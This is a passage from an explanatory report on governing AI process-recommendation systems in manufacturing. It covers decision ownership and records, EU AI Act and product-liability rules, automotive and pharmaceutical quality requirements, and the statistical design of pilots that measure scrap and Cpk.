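| Maintain the model and state what it doesn't predict | Data team leader | Return the system to shadow mode |
| Keep the approved window up to date | Process engineer | Narrow or suspend the window immediately |
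| Accept or refuse a single change | Operator | Refuse, restore the old setting and set parts aside |
| Check the result | Quality manager | Hold parts back from shipment |
| Allow time for checks | Production manager | Lower the output target |

The software supplier is outside the plant's management, so the contract should require it to report known problems and announce updates before installing them.

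This arrangement deliberately limits the operator's duty to things that someone at the machine can notice, such as a dirty sensor. The operator shouldn't have to guess whether a two-year-old trial still applies. To make the engineer's check more reliable, the plant can have the software suspend the window whenever someone records a new resin grade, and stop making recommendations until the engineer confirms the window. This would have prevented the weak parts.

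The owners also need deputies. If the process engineer works only during the day, urgent questions at night will fall to the operator. The plant can put another engineer on call, or have the system hold back any recommendation that the operator isn't qualified to decide on.

Adding more signatures is a poor substitute for clear ownership. If one reviewer catches 60% of bad changes, two equally careful reviewers working independently will catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, they will catch 51% together, fewer than one careful reviewer would alone.

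### Matching the decision to the change

| | Inside the window and reversible | Inside the window but hard to reverse | Outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Lower holding pressure to 390 bar | Spray another phosphor layer on an LED panel | Lower holding pressure to 360 bar |
| Who decides | Operator | Process engineer, after consulting the operator | Process engineer and quality manager, plus the customer if its approval is necessary |
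| Before the change | Run the automatic checks | Repeat the measurement that prompted it | Plan a supervised trial |
| After the change | Test length and strength before shipping | Inspect the panel before the next stage | Keep the trial parts separate and repeat the approval tests |
| If it goes wrong | Operator restores 420 bar | Quality manager holds the panel | Process engineer ends the trial |

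If the plant uses a closed loop for some reversible changes, the owner of the limits answers for the whole range of permitted settings.

In the weak-parts case, the operator could return the pressure to 420 bar within one cycle, but nobody could strengthen the parts that the customer had already received. A pressure change is fully reversible only while the plant still has the parts made with it. The quality manager therefore needs to finish the strength test before those parts leave, which may mean holding them for a few hours.

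### What to record

A decision record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For the weak parts, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Length model 3.2, trained before the resin change |
| Input data | Last 25 parts averaged 50.03 mm; mould at 54°C; no resin data |
| Recommendation and uncertainty | 420 to 390 bar; expected average 50.00 ± 0.01 mm; strength not predicted |
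| Checks passed | Machine limits, approved window (version 4), distance from past data |
| Person | Night-shift operator |
| Reason | "Parts running long, no other problem seen" |
| Time | Shown at 02:10, accepted at 02:12 |
| Setting actually applied | 390 bar, read back from the machine |
| Result | Average length 50.00 mm; strength not tested |
| Rollback | 420 bar restored after seven days; 20,160 parts affected |

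Software can fill in most of these entries automatically. It should save a copy of the input data, because a later correction to the database could hide what the model received. It also has to read the setting from the machine, since an operator may accept a change of 30 bar but make one of only 10. The result arrives later, so the record should stay open until the person responsible has completed the follow-up check. In this example, the words "strength not tested" would have shown the quality manager what was missing before the customer found out.

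The record also limits the size of a recall. Suppose the last good strength test took place three weeks before the pressure change. If nobody knows when the change happened, the plant has to suspect all four weeks of production since the test, or about 80,000 parts. If the time was recorded, the plant can start with the 20,160 parts made after the change.

A log that names only the operator would make a moral crumple zone more likely. The entries for the model and the window should therefore also name the owner of each, so that an investigator can ask the engineer why version 4 of the window was still in use.

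### Refusals and inaction

Suppose that three nights before the change, a different operator had refused the same recommendation, noting that parts made from the new resin seemed brittle. If the system had recorded only accepted changes, the next operator would have seen the recommendation with no sign that anyone had objected to it. A recorded refusal helps only if somebody has to respond, so the process engineer should review such objections before the system repeats the recommendation.

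Leaving a setting alone can also cause harm. If an operator refuses a good correction and overlong parts reach the customer, the plant needs to know what the system recommended and why the operator refused. The record should separate refusals from recommendations that the operator postponed or never saw. It should also show when the system was running but recommended nothing, and when it was offline. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a person ignored a warning or the system failed to give one.

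Recording only accepted changes also distorts the plant's view of the system. Suppose operators accept 300 recommendations in a month and refuse another 100. Bad batches follow six of the accepted recommendations and five of the refused ones. A log of accepted changes would contain six failures, which seem to count against the system. The full log would show bad batches after 2% of accepted recommendations and 5% of refused ones. This difference doesn't prove that accepting the recommendations helped, because operators may have refused changes mainly on difficult batches, but without records of the refusals, the plant couldn't investigate whether it did.

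## What law and quality standards require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These rules will probably not apply to a system that only recommends a holding pressure. A system that recommends process settings can become high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating workers. Other rules often affect a plant sooner. A car-parts supplier may need its customer's approval for a new setting, and a medicines manufacturer may need a regulator's.

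### When the system is a safety component

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk if certain EU safety laws cover the product it belongs to and require an outside body to assess that product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a plant uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

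Most process recommendations therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A wrong pressure that makes a moulded part too long, for example, only wastes the part. But calling the software "quality control" would not exempt it if a wrong pressure could burst a hose next to the operator.

Two questions remain open. One is how to judge a failure when the machine has separate protection, such as a relief valve that makes an otherwise dangerous pressure harmless. An engineer would normally assess the whole machine, but the amended definition doesn't settle the point.

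It is also unclear whether danger from the finished part counts, such as a weak bracket that injures someone long after it leaves the plant. The definition of a safety component covers components of a product, and software on a factory server isn't a component of the bracket it helps to make. However, the new Article 6(1b) treats any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, without repeating that it must be part of a product. A broad reading could bring in many systems used to make brake or aircraft parts. The narrow reading fits better with the amendment's stated aim of stopping the high-risk category from growing beyond what the risks justify.

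### When the log evaluates workers

Annex III covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about matters such as promotion and dismissal. A log of accepted and refused recommendations can become such a system.

Engineers who use the log to find missing constraints are evaluating the recommendations, but the software is evaluating people if it also ranks operators by how often they accept good advice and a manager uses the ranking to set bonuses. The Act's high-risk rules will apply to that use from 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only minor tasks, but the exemption does not cover this use because it excludes systems that profile people, and automatically scoring someone's performance at work is a form of profiling.

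The plant could also take on the legal duties of the system's provider, the company that developed it. Under Article 25, this happens when a user changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the provider had specified this and the plant still added a ranking of operators, the plant would have to produce the documentation without the provider's help.

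It is less clear how the law applies if a manager exports the log and counts each operator's refusals in a spreadsheet, because the counting doesn't use AI. The argument that an AI system is evaluating the operators is stronger if the model decides which refusals were mistakes.

Data protection law applies to a log that names operators. In Germany, employers also need the works council's agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. A plant that wants the log only for engineering can limit who sees the names and state in writing that managers may not use the log to rate staff. These limits would also make operators more likely to give honest reasons for refusing a change.

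### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
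- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, here the plant using the system. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

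These articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, including the authority to reject a recommendation. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It is also unsettled whether habitual approval by a trained operator would count as effective oversight, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and authorities haven't enforced them.

When the system evaluates workers, the operator being rated most needs this protection. A manager must be able to understand the operator's score and disregard it. Letting the operator reject a pressure setting does not correct an unfair rating.

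If a system is not high-risk, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each change, so it allows a plant to run a closed loop. Article 4 still requires the plant to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use the system sensibly, but under the amended text the plant doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Workplace-safety law also requires employers to assess risks and train people to use equipment.

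### The new dates and the dispute over machinery

The European Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
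|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new production data counts as a significant change.

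The amendment also means that almost none of the Act will apply directly to AI safety components in machines, which the high-risk rules would otherwise have covered. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council say they made the changes partly because machine makers might have faced overlapping requirements under two laws, and because delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cooley reports that companies and member states had raised similar concerns, since without the standards companies could not be sure how to show that they complied.

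In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation to the treatment of machinery. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake doesn't engage, and which keeps no record that could show why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody knows how completely its safeguards will transfer to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

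The amendment supports their point about duplication, since it lists existing provisions that let manufacturers combine AI checks with their other risk and quality checks. But the gap in protection is smaller than their article suggests. The high-risk rules for machinery were not due until August 2027, and other regulated products face the same one-year delay. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the essential health and safety requirements for machines still apply in full. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require some records of safety-related decisions by machines with self-evolving behaviour.

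The unions have a stronger case on what the new requirements will contain. The Commission must carry over the requirements of Article 14, but the list of provisions doesn't include Article 26. A plant could therefore receive a machine designed for human oversight but have no duty under AI law to appoint someone with the training and authority to oversee it. Workplace-safety law would fill only part of this gap.

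### Who is liable for a defective part

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

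Suppose the weak parts in the earlier example were latches for a folding pushchair, and one breaks and injures a child. The pushchair's manufacturer is liable for the defective pushchair, and the moulding plant is liable as the manufacturer of the defective component. The family can claim the full amount from either company, even though a model recommended the pressure, every automatic check passed and the operator acted reasonably. The directive doesn't make the operator liable, because it applies to businesses in the supply chain, not to their employees.

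It is less clear whether the company that supplied the recommendation software would be liable. The directive counts software as a component only if it is integrated into a product or interconnected with it. The recommendation software helped to make the latch but isn't part of it. The family could instead argue that the software was itself a defective product. A court would then have to decide how safe people may expect such software to be, and whether its error caused the injury even though an operator approved the change.

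The directive compensates people, not companies, and doesn't cover the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes. The plant therefore can't use it to recover the cost of a week's scrapped latches. Whether it can recover that loss depends on its contract with the software supplier and on national contract law.

A plant may be able to avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would not help with the weak latches, because an ordinary strength test would have found the weakness. A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If the pushchair company had ordered the plant to use 390 bar, the plant would have a better case.

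Records matter more under the new rules. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the plant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the decision record for the pressure change. If the plant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that courts can require companies to present evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially. An entry such as "strength not tested" could help the family prove its case, but omitting it would make it harder for the plant to find and recall the other latches.

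The published directive referred to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December, so the new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December onwards. This includes a latch from a plant that installed its software years earlier.

The directive also depends on national laws, because it can't by itself impose duties on private companies. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted such laws by late summer 2026. Another twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that Germany planned for its law to take effect on 9 December. Austria's justice ministry published a draft only on 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). If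 a country misses the deadline, its older product liability law still applies, but courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ on some points. Finland, for example, excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption in technically complex cases. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this wording.

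### Customer approval in car manufacturing

Many carmakers require their suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, the car industry's quality-management standard, although it isn't a law. The standard requires a supplier to assess the risks of a process change, validate the change before using it in production, and record when it took effect. For each product, a control plan lists what the supplier must control, the permitted values, how to check them and what to do if something goes wrong.

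The customer usually gives approval through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP). Before regular deliveries begin, the supplier uses its production tools and process to make a trial batch, normally of at least 300 consecutive parts. It then submits evidence such as measurements, material and performance tests, the control plan and a capability study.

If the approved control plan allows a holding pressure of 380 to 440 bar, a change from 420 to 390 normally needs no new approval. A change to 360 requires revising the control plan and asking whether the customer wants a new submission. The exact rules vary because carmakers add their own requirements.

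PPAP also requires suppliers to notify the customer before changing a material. In the weak-parts example, the plant therefore had to report the new resin whatever its AI system recommended. But new tests at the usual 420 bar would have passed, because the parts became weak only at 390 bar. The plant would have had to test the new resin at both ends of the approved window to make that window reliable.

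A recommendation that only recentres a process may also fall short of PPAP requirements. For characteristics that the customer designates as special, a capability index above 1.67 is generally acceptable under the PPAP manual, and one below 1.33 is generally unacceptable. If the moulded part's length were such a characteristic, the change that raised its Cpk from 1.00 to 1.25 would still leave the index below 1.33. With the process centred, the plant would have to reduce the standard deviation from 0.040 mm to less than 0.030 mm to exceed 1.67.

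The 2016 edition of IATF 16949 doesn't specify whether installing an AI recommendation system is a process change. In advisory mode, a supplier can argue that operators still choose a pressure from the same approved range. This argument is weaker for a closed loop, because the control plan may list the setting as manual. It is safer to ask the customer before switching the system on. The standard also requires approved alternatives for some process controls in case those controls fail, so a plant that depends on a closed loop should have a documented way to run without it.

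### Validated ranges in medicines

Medicines manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of legally backed rules for making medicines consistently. They have to validate a process, which means showing that it reliably makes an acceptable product within defined ranges.

ICH Q8, an international guideline on pharmaceutical development, distinguishes a range for one parameter from a design space, which covers combinations of parameters. Suppose a manufacturer shows that a powder dries properly at 50 to 70°C when drying takes 30 minutes, and in 20 to 40 minutes when the temperature is 60°C. It has not shown that 70°C for 40 minutes is acceptable. Software that checks the two settings separately would allow this untested combination. Once a regulator has approved a design space, the manufacturer can change settings within it without further approval, but normally needs approval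 to move outside it.

The EU has drafted specific rules for AI in *Annex 22*, a new annex to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The European Commission and PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft together. It covers machine-learning models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that don't keep learning during use and that always give the same output for the same input. This would exclude language models and any controller that retrains itself. It might also exclude a recommender that generates random candidate settings, although fixing its random numbers in advance would make its output repeatable.

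Under the draft, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. It would then have to define that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. For some critical uses, it might also have to review or test every output. The requirement to monitor the reviewer's consistency goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act.

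Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer would therefore need to measure how well its operators do the job before introducing the model. It would also have to consider retesting the model after any change to the process. In the moulding example, a similar rule would have made someone ask whether the length model and its checks were still adequate for the new resin.

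Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes an AI tool that classified the risk of production incidents. Its developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and rated every incident at the packaging site low or medium, including some that were high-risk. The quality team found each rating plausible and noticed the error only when it compared several months of results by site. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows why a plant should review recommendations in groups as well as individually.

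The draft Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments and was still not final on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said it expected a final text by the end of the year. The draft's ban on language models and adaptive models in critical uses may not remain in that text. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop held in June and July 2026, reports that consultation responses suggested support for potentially allowing such models. The agency asked experts what safeguards the models would need, how much human oversight should remain, and whether some decisions are too critical for these models even with both. Until Annex 22 applies, manufacturers must follow the general rules for computerised systems in Annex 11, which last had a substantive update in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

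The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on general manufacturing rules, which require written process controls and a quality unit with authority to approve or reject products, whatever type of model the plant uses. Changes to an approved process may need the FDA's approval in advance, depending on how much they could affect the product. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions proposed judging a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that provides the only evidence of quality would therefore need more testing than one whose results the plant also checks in a laboratory.

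Another FDA draft from the same month, on controlling medicines during production, advised manufacturers who use a process model to also test the material or monitor the process, because the model's assumptions may stop holding during an unexpected disturbance. The agency has already objected to some uses of AI under its existing rules. According to the software vendor Scilife, an FDA warning letter to a manufacturer in April 2026 included a separate section on inappropriate use of AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing.

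## Designing a pilot against scrap and process capability

To find out whether recommendations improve its products, a plant must compare parts made with the advice to parts made without it under otherwise similar conditions. Suppose the plant that moulds the 50 mm part has returned to its original resin after the trouble with weak parts, and its data team has extended the model to predict strength and surface defects as well as length. The plant makes a million of these parts a year and scraps 4% of them. Each scrapped part costs $2, so one percentage point of scrap costs $20,000 a year. The system also costs $20,000 a year, so the advice has to lower the scrap rate by at least one percentage point to pay for itself.

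A system that corrected only the length could never do this, because only about 0.14% of parts are outside the length specification. Before planning a pilot, engineers should check that the advice could change the chosen measure enough to matter.

### From past data to wider use

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Whether the recommendations look sensible and stay within limits | What would have happened if someone had followed them |
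| Shadow mode | Whether live data arrive complete and on time | How operators would respond |
| Advisory mode with logged decisions | Which recommendations operators follow, and why they refuse others | Whether the advice caused any change in scrap |
| Controlled comparison | The effect on scrap and Cpk on this line in these weeks | The effect on other lines and materials |
| Wider use | Whether the gain lasts | What would happen without the system, unless some batches still run without it |

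Replay takes little effort, but its results are easy to overinterpret. In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) used 7,990 records from a line that moulds trim for car windscreens. They trained two models on half the records and derived a recommended range for each important setting. In the other half, 1.00% of the parts were defective. They then counted only the parts in that half whose settings happened to fall within the recommended ranges. Of these, 2 of 971 were defective (0.21%) with one model, and 3 of 2,317 (0.13%) with the other.

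Hong and colleagues describe this as a decrease in the defect rate, but nobody had changed a setting. The parts inside the ranges may have come from better resin or a steadier shift. For two narrower sets of ranges, the records contained no parts. They took this as a sign that the line would produce no defects there, but it only means that past data can't test that advice.

*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a replay method called "advisor mode", although no operator takes part. At each step of a past batch, the controller receives the plant's actual state and calculates what it would have done. The controller's own model predicts the improvement, so a mistake in the model affects both the advice and the estimate of its benefit.

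In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) studied machine routing at Hitachi ABB. They first estimated the benefit of their recommendations from 240 past batches that they had kept out of the model's training. They considered this insufficient because the other production steps had varied too, so they followed it with an experiment.

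Shadow mode tests the system's connection to the plant. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a medical review, lists problems that appear only on live data, such as missing inputs, delays and too many alerts. Hospitals have more published experience with such trials than factories do, but their methods still vary widely and they lack clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A plant therefore has to set its own conditions for moving beyond shadow mode.

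*BALLAST* (2026) proposes numerical conditions for a security system that keeps changing an industrial control system's configuration to make attacks harder. The system spends at least 14 days in shadow mode and can leave only after its prediction error has stayed below a set level for seven days in a row. For the next 14 days, it makes changes half as often and with twice the usual safety margin. It passes if it completes 5,000 changes without a violation, which would be good evidence that the true violation rate is below about 0.06%. After only 50 recommendations without a violation, a moulding line's true rate could still be almost 6%.

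### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest pilot compares scrap in the month before the system starts with scrap in the month after, but many things besides the system can lower scrap between the two months.

Managers often try a new system on the machine with the worst results. Suppose 20 machines all average 4% scrap, and each machine's monthly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The worst machine in any month will show about 4.9%. Because of regression to the mean, it will probably be back near 4% the next month, whether or not anyone installs the new system.

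New material can have an effect just as large. In the earlier example of damp and dry resin, scrap was 4.65% when each kind made up half of production. If a drier delivery raises the share of dry resin to 80%, scrap falls to 3.6% even though operators choose the pressure as before.

The extra attention of a trial can also change how people work (the Hawthorne effect). *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in the practices with the posters and in those without, while public health data showed a fall. Without the second group, the posters would have looked successful. The size of this effect in a factory is unknown, since 18 of the 19 studies in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* come from the health sciences.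 The safest course is to give the comparison group the same measurements and visits from engineers.

After their experiment, Senoner and colleagues helped Hitachi ABB apply the method to another product and compared its yield from February to June 2020 with that in July and August. The company had chosen that product because its yield was low, so regression to the mean could explain part of any improvement. The large production volume makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of other changes that summer.

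### Four designs for a controlled comparison

| Design | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of batches | Batches are short and settings take effect quickly | Operators may apply what they learned from the advice to other batches |
| Alternating periods on one line | The advice affects the whole line at once | Effects carry over from one period to the next |
| Factorial trial | Two or more changes may affect each other | The number of combinations grows quickly |
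| Staggered introduction across lines | The plant can't keep switching the system on and off | A plant has few lines to compare |

Before each batch, a computer randomly assigns the operator to see the advice or not. This tends to divide good and bad resin, day and night shifts, and careful and careless operators evenly between the two groups, or arms, of the trial. In batches where the operator doesn't see the advice, the system can run in shadow mode and record what it would have recommended. Engineers can then compare only the batches in both arms for which the system had a recommendation.

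Operators remember earlier advice, which complicates this design. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time. If advice lowered scrap by 1.0 point at first but only 0.6 points after two months, because operators had stopped checking it, a short trial would overstate the lasting benefit. A trial that gives every operator advice on half the batches also gives them less practice with it than they would get in normal use.

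Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people get the advice throughout, some never get it, and the rest gain or lose it at random dates. The performance of those who lose it shows whether their own judgement has declined. But a basic version with five periods needs at least ten operators, more than many production lines have.

A switchback design turns the advice on and off for a whole line in alternating periods. A line that makes 960 parts a shift produces 57,600 parts in 60 shifts, but if the advice changes only between shifts, there are only 60 independent assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone can give a false impression of how much a trial can detect. The order of the periods also matters, because strict alternation in a plant with two shifts a day would give the advice to every day shift and no night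 shifts. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) finds that balancing such regular patterns improves a design most, followed by choosing a good average period length.

A factorial trial tests every combination of two or more changes. It could have revealed the weak parts before they reached the customer. Suppose the plant had moulded parts from both resins at both pressures and measured the average breaking force:

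| | 420 bar | 390 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Original resin | 60 newtons | 58 newtons |
| Recycled resin | 59 newtons | 51 newtons |

Lower pressure reduces the breaking force by 2 newtons with the original resin and by 8 with the recycled one, a difference that changing only one factor at a time would have missed. With an average of 51 newtons, some parts would break below the required 50.

The Hitachi ABB experiment used a factorial design with two production steps. The company split one batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, into four groups of six. One group went through the recommended machine at both steps, one at only the first step, one at only the second, and the last at neither. Everything else stayed the same. The last group went through the machines with the worst records, so the difference between it and the fully treated group was larger than the gain over normal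 practice. A moulding plant should let the operators in its comparison group work as they usually do.

With staggered introduction, each line starts using the system on a different date, in random order, and engineers compare the lines that have started with those still waiting. Three lines can start in only six orders, so even if the system had no effect, the most favourable order would come up one time in six. That is too often for the random order alone to give a convincing result. Four lines can start in 24 orders, which reduces the chance to one in 24.

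If the plant can't choose the order at random, it can use synthetic control to build a comparison from several untreated lines. This method weights the untreated lines so that their weighted average matches the treated line's past results. It works only if the match would have continued without the new system. Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, used synthetic control to evaluate an airline pricing system in a 17-week pilot because randomisation was not feasible.

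A controller already on the machine can hide the effect of a change in any of these designs, just as it can hide a blocked cooling channel. Using a simulated chemical plant, Capaci, Bergquist and colleagues (2017) show in *Exploring the Use of Design of Experiments in Industrial Processes* that the effect then appears in the settings the controller adjusts. The pilot should therefore record those adjustments too.

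### Carry-over between periods

A mould that takes 20 minutes to reach a new temperature makes parts under partly old conditions during that time. Suppose scrap is 4% without the advice and 3% with it, the plant switches between the two every hour, and the old scrap rate persists for the first 20 minutes. The hours with advice then average 3.33% and the hours without it 3.67%, so the measured benefit is a third of a percentage point instead of one point. With four-hour periods, it would be 0.83 points. Leaving out the first 20 minutes after each switch gives the correct one point in both cases, but it excludes a third of the parts from the one-hour periods and a twelfth from the four-hour ones.

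Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyse the case in which carry-over fades gradually but never quite disappears. With a standard switchback design, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error requires a trial eight times as long. If the data from an interval after each switch are discarded, the trial needs to be only a little over four times as long.

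To find out how long the interval should be, engineers can change the setting a few times before the pilot and plot how long the parts take to settle. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a more formal series of experiments for the same purpose.

Hu and Wager's result does not cover effects that persist or accumulate, and both kinds occur in factories. An operator who has learned that 390 bar works may keep using it after the advice is switched off, and a worn tool stays worn. Returning the machine to its standard settings at every switch only partly solves the first problem, because the operator can change them again. The log should therefore record changes operators make without advice.

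### How many batches the pilot needs

For a comparison of two scrap rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of parts in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 4% to 3%, the result is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300 parts.

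This assumes that every part is independent, but parts from the same batch share the same resin, mould temperature and operator. The within-batch correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between batches. With m parts per batch, the required number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.02 and batches contain 200 parts, the design effect is 4.98. Each arm then needs about 26,400 parts, or 132 batches. At 4% scrap, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the underlying scrap rates of different batches have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points.

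| Parts per batch | Design effect | Batches per arm | Parts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 210 | 10,500 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 132 | 26,400 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 112 | 112,000 |

Making batches five times as large reduces the number of batches needed by only 20. This trial needs at least 106 batches per arm, however many parts each batch contains. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake of the same kind, in which researchers count individual students and ignore their classes.

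*Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* notes that the required sample size is very sensitive to the correlation within clusters, which medical researchers find hard to estimate in advance. With batches of 200 as the clusters, a correlation of 0.01 would require 80 batches per arm, and a correlation of 0.05 would require about 290. A factory has an advantage because it can calculate the correlation from the scrap records of several hundred past batches.

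Naqvi and colleagues recommend basing the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter, rather than on the effect seen in a small preliminary trial. In the moulding plant, that difference is the one-point fall that would cover the system's cost. They add that a trial just large enough to detect an effect usually measures its size poorly. If the plant measured a one-point fall with 132 batches per arm, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the advice would almost certainly have helped but might not have covered its cost.

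A pilot usually needs fewer parts to detect a change in a measured quantity than in a count of failures. Coleman and Montgomery (1993) argue in *A Systematic Approach to Planning for a Designed Industrial Experiment* that yield and failure rates are inferior measures because they show only where the specification cuts through a range of values. The plant would need about 30 independent parts per arm to detect a shift in average length from 50.03 to 50.00 mm, but nearly 9,000 to detect the resulting fall in length defects. The plant still has to count scrap because scrap costs money, but measured length and strength can give an earlier indication of whether the advice is working.

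### How much a measured Cpk can vary

For the uncertainty of a Cpk estimated from n parts, NIST gives an approximation that corresponds to this standard error:

SE = √(1/(9n) + Cpk²/(2(n − 1)))

For a measured Cpk of 1.33 from 50 parts, the standard error is 0.142, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.05 to 1.61. The interval narrows to 1.13 to 1.53 with 100 parts and 1.23 to 1.43 with 400. Comparing two samples combines their uncertainties. If Cpk is 1.00 for 100 parts made without advice and 1.25 for 100 parts made with it, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 0.01 to 0.49.

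NIST considers the approximation valid only for samples of at least 25 parts. The approximation also requires independent parts and, like Cpk itself, a stable process with nearly normal output. If the lengths are skewed, the plant can transform them or use a percentile-based version of Cpk. That version depends on the lengths that only 0.135% of parts (about one in 740) fall below at one end or exceed at the other, so a sample of 100 can't measure them directly.

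The measuring system also has to be sound. In Coleman and Montgomery's example of machining jet-engine impellers, measurement error was about a hundredth of the normal deviation in blade shape. They found that many experimenters didn't know how precise their instruments were.

Cpk can also rise when the parts are no better. The moulded part has a Cpk of 1.00, with a mean of 50.03 mm and a standard deviation of 0.040 mm. Any of the following would raise it without changing a single part:

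| Change in the calculation | New Cpk |
|---|---|
| Use only the spread within batches, 0.030 mm, and ignore differences between them | 1.33 |
| Replace a gauge whose error has a standard deviation of 0.020 mm with a nearly perfect one | 1.15 |
| Widen the specification from ±0.15 to ±0.20 mm | 1.42 |

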